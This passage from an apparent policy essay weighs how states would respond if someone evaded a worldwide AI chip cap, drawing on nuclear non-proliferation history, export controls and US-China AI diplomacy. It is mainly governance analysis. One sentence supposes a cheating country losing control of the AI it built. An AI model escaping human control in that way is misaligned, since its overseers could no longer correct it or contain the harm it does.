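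Today's AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s, because any company could build a cluster from mass-market processors then, whereas AI chips come from a few designers and mostly from one manufacturer. The density test also catches many designs that split a powerful chip into smaller ones. But a threshold that is useful today could still become useless, even without smuggling, because better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs and Huawei's chips are improving.

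### Nuclear weapons: staying bound when someone leaves

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty responded very differently to cheating. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States offered it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. That agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

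North Korea's evasion first brought it a concession and later sanctions. The other members did not relax the rules for themselves. Japan and South Korea had the most to fear and the industry to build bombs quickly, but both stayed in the treaty, and no other member left in the two decades after North Korea did.

An important reason is that the United States had promised to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so neither needed its own to deter North Korea. Both also depended heavily on American trade and military support. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that sanctions look less effective than they are because the threat of them has stopped countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes, and the countries that go ahead are mostly those with less to lose.

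A chip treaty could use the same pressure on a small country that depends on members for its chips and trade, but this would work much less well on China or the United States. The American nuclear guarantee also let Japan stay safe without building nuclear weapons to match North Korea's, and it is unclear what could provide similar protection in AI. If a country that cheated gained only somewhat better AI, a stronger ally could share its own models with the countries that kept to the limit. But if the cheating country gained a decisive advantage, or lost control of what it had built, no ally could protect them afterwards.

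The treaty permits the American arsenal, and North Korea's small one also never came close to matching it, so the United States could enforce the rule without breaking it. Under a worldwide chip cap, a cheat might overtake the states enforcing the cap.

### Letting one's own developers keep up

The United States has never accepted a worldwide limit, so there is no direct evidence of how it would treat its own developers after someone broke one. The nearest evidence is what companies and officials say about slowing down while a rival continues.

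In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires before it develops more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

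This works like a private escalator clause, except that a competitor can trigger it without breaking any rule. A Chinese developer could trigger it by using smuggled chips to catch up, and OpenAI could trigger it using chips it had bought legally. Better enforcement against China would therefore rarely be enough to satisfy the condition.

Supporters of export controls hope that a lead will give American developers time to be careful, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to slow down. After meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes". He accused China of wanting to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Anthropic, by contrast, gave the lack of a lead as a reason not to pause.

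Trump's estimate is longer than the four-to-seven-month gap that the UK AI Security Institute measured on cyber tasks, though that test covered only one kind of ability. If American leaders believe they are a year ahead, news of a few thousand smuggled chips is unlikely to change how fast they let their developers go, since their policy was already to continue at full speed.

At the September summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Xi said in Shenzhen that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These agreements don't limit anyone's chips or training runs. Such talks could still be useful under a future treaty, because a government that detected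 a suspicious data centre could ask about it before abandoning its own limits. In 1938, Japan's refusal to answer a similar question about its warships was enough to raise the limit on battleships.

### When each response is likely

Governments tighten controls most readily when the controls hurt someone else. The November 2026 rule hurts cloud companies in Southeast Asia and their Chinese customers, but it exempts American-owned companies. Public embarrassment over evasion also makes tightening more likely. Smuggling cases worth billions of dollars had been known for months without leading to the rule, but a scandal about one executive then seems to have brought it forward within days.

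A government is more likely to relax controls on an evading country if that country can retaliate, if domestic companies want to sell to it, and if officials can claim that it would get similar goods anyway. China had all three advantages in 2025, whereas a small country that imports its chips and exports nothing essential would have none. Third countries benefit when exporters want their business and diplomats want their goodwill, which is why the United States withdrew the worldwide rule so quickly. The Commerce Department eased controls for the United Arab Emirates as late as July 2026.

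Whether controls are relaxed or tightened also depends on who can change them. The president could allow H200 sales without asking Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills before Congress in December 2026, would let lawmakers block chip licences for countries such as China, much as they can block arms sales. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that such laws would stop a future president from trading the controls away, but warns that an administration can enforce a law half-heartedly. The Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have promised more hearings. A law would make relaxation slower and more public, though its thresholds could go out of date faster than Congress revised them.

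States are more likely to lift their own limits when a cheating state's gains threaten them directly, they have time to match those gains, and they fear losing more than they fear the technology. All three conditions held for battleships in 1938. States are more likely to keep their limits, as Japan and South Korea did, when the cheating state remains weak and an ally protects them. Sabotage is most likely when the danger is close, the target is a large site, and its owner cannot retaliate very strongly.

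A small country that evaded a worldwide chip cap would therefore probably face sanctions or sabotage, and the other members could keep their limits. If China or the United States broke the cap, punishment would be costly and sabotage would risk war between nuclear powers. The other country would have strong reasons to resume its own AI development, unless its leaders believed that winning the race was as dangerous as losing it.
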